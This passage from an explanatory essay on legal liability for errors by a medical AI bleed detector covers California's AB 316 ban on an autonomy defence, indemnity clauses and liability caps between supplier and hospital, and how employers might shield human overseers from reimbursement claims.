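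Yao points out that the law excludes autonomy only as a standalone defence. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence of other people's comparative fault. The bleed detector's supplier could argue that the radiologist should have caught the error or that the hospital ignored the instructions, but it could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had made its own decision.

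AB 316 therefore bars an argument that would have left the patient with nobody to sue, but it does little about the problem Elish describes. If anything, a provider that can't blame its software has more reason to blame the overseer. Courts would have to prevent that by basing the overseer's share of fault on what the overseer could realistically have done.

### What indemnity clauses can change

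Providers and deployers often try to agree in advance, by contract, how to divide liability between them. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. For example, a hospital might promise to reimburse the supplier for any claim arising from clinical use of the software. The clause does not change whom the patient can sue or for how much, because the patient did not agree to the contract.

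An indemnity clause can change who finally pays. Under several liability, the supplier would pay the patient $900,000 and then recover it from the hospital. If the hospital also paid its employed radiologist's share, it would bear the full $3 million, although the jury had assigned it only half the blame.

A cap on liability can have a similar effect. Suppose the contract caps the supplier's liability to the hospital at one year's fees, or $100,000, and the patient collects the whole $3 million from the hospital under joint and several liability. The hospital would ordinarily seek $900,000 from the supplier, but if the cap covers such claims, it would recover only $100,000.

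American courts usually require clear wording in a contract clause that passes on the cost of a company's own negligence, and many refuse to enforce such a clause for gross negligence. The EU directive protects the injured person but leaves businesses fairly free to divide the cost among themselves.

An indemnity can still affect patients indirectly. It is worth only as much as the party giving it can pay, and professional insurance often excludes liability the policyholder has assumed by contract. Bauer also cites insurance exclusions for generative AI introduced in January 2026. A small clinic that signs a broad indemnity could become insolvent after one large claim, and in a state with several liability its other injured patients would lose the clinic's share of their damages. A supplier that expects full reimbursement also has less reason to reduce its product's miss rate, which the clinic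 cannot do itself.

A better contract would make each party pay for the failures it controls. The supplier would cover undisclosed weaknesses and unannounced changes to the software, and the hospital would cover poor training, understaffing and ignored instructions. Both would have to carry insurance for these obligations.

The overseer usually takes no part in these negotiations. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover damages from a lorry driver whose negligence had injured a colleague. British insurers later agreed not to use the ruling except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. A hospital could similarly protect its AI overseers by promising in their employment contracts not to seek reimbursement for honest mistakes.
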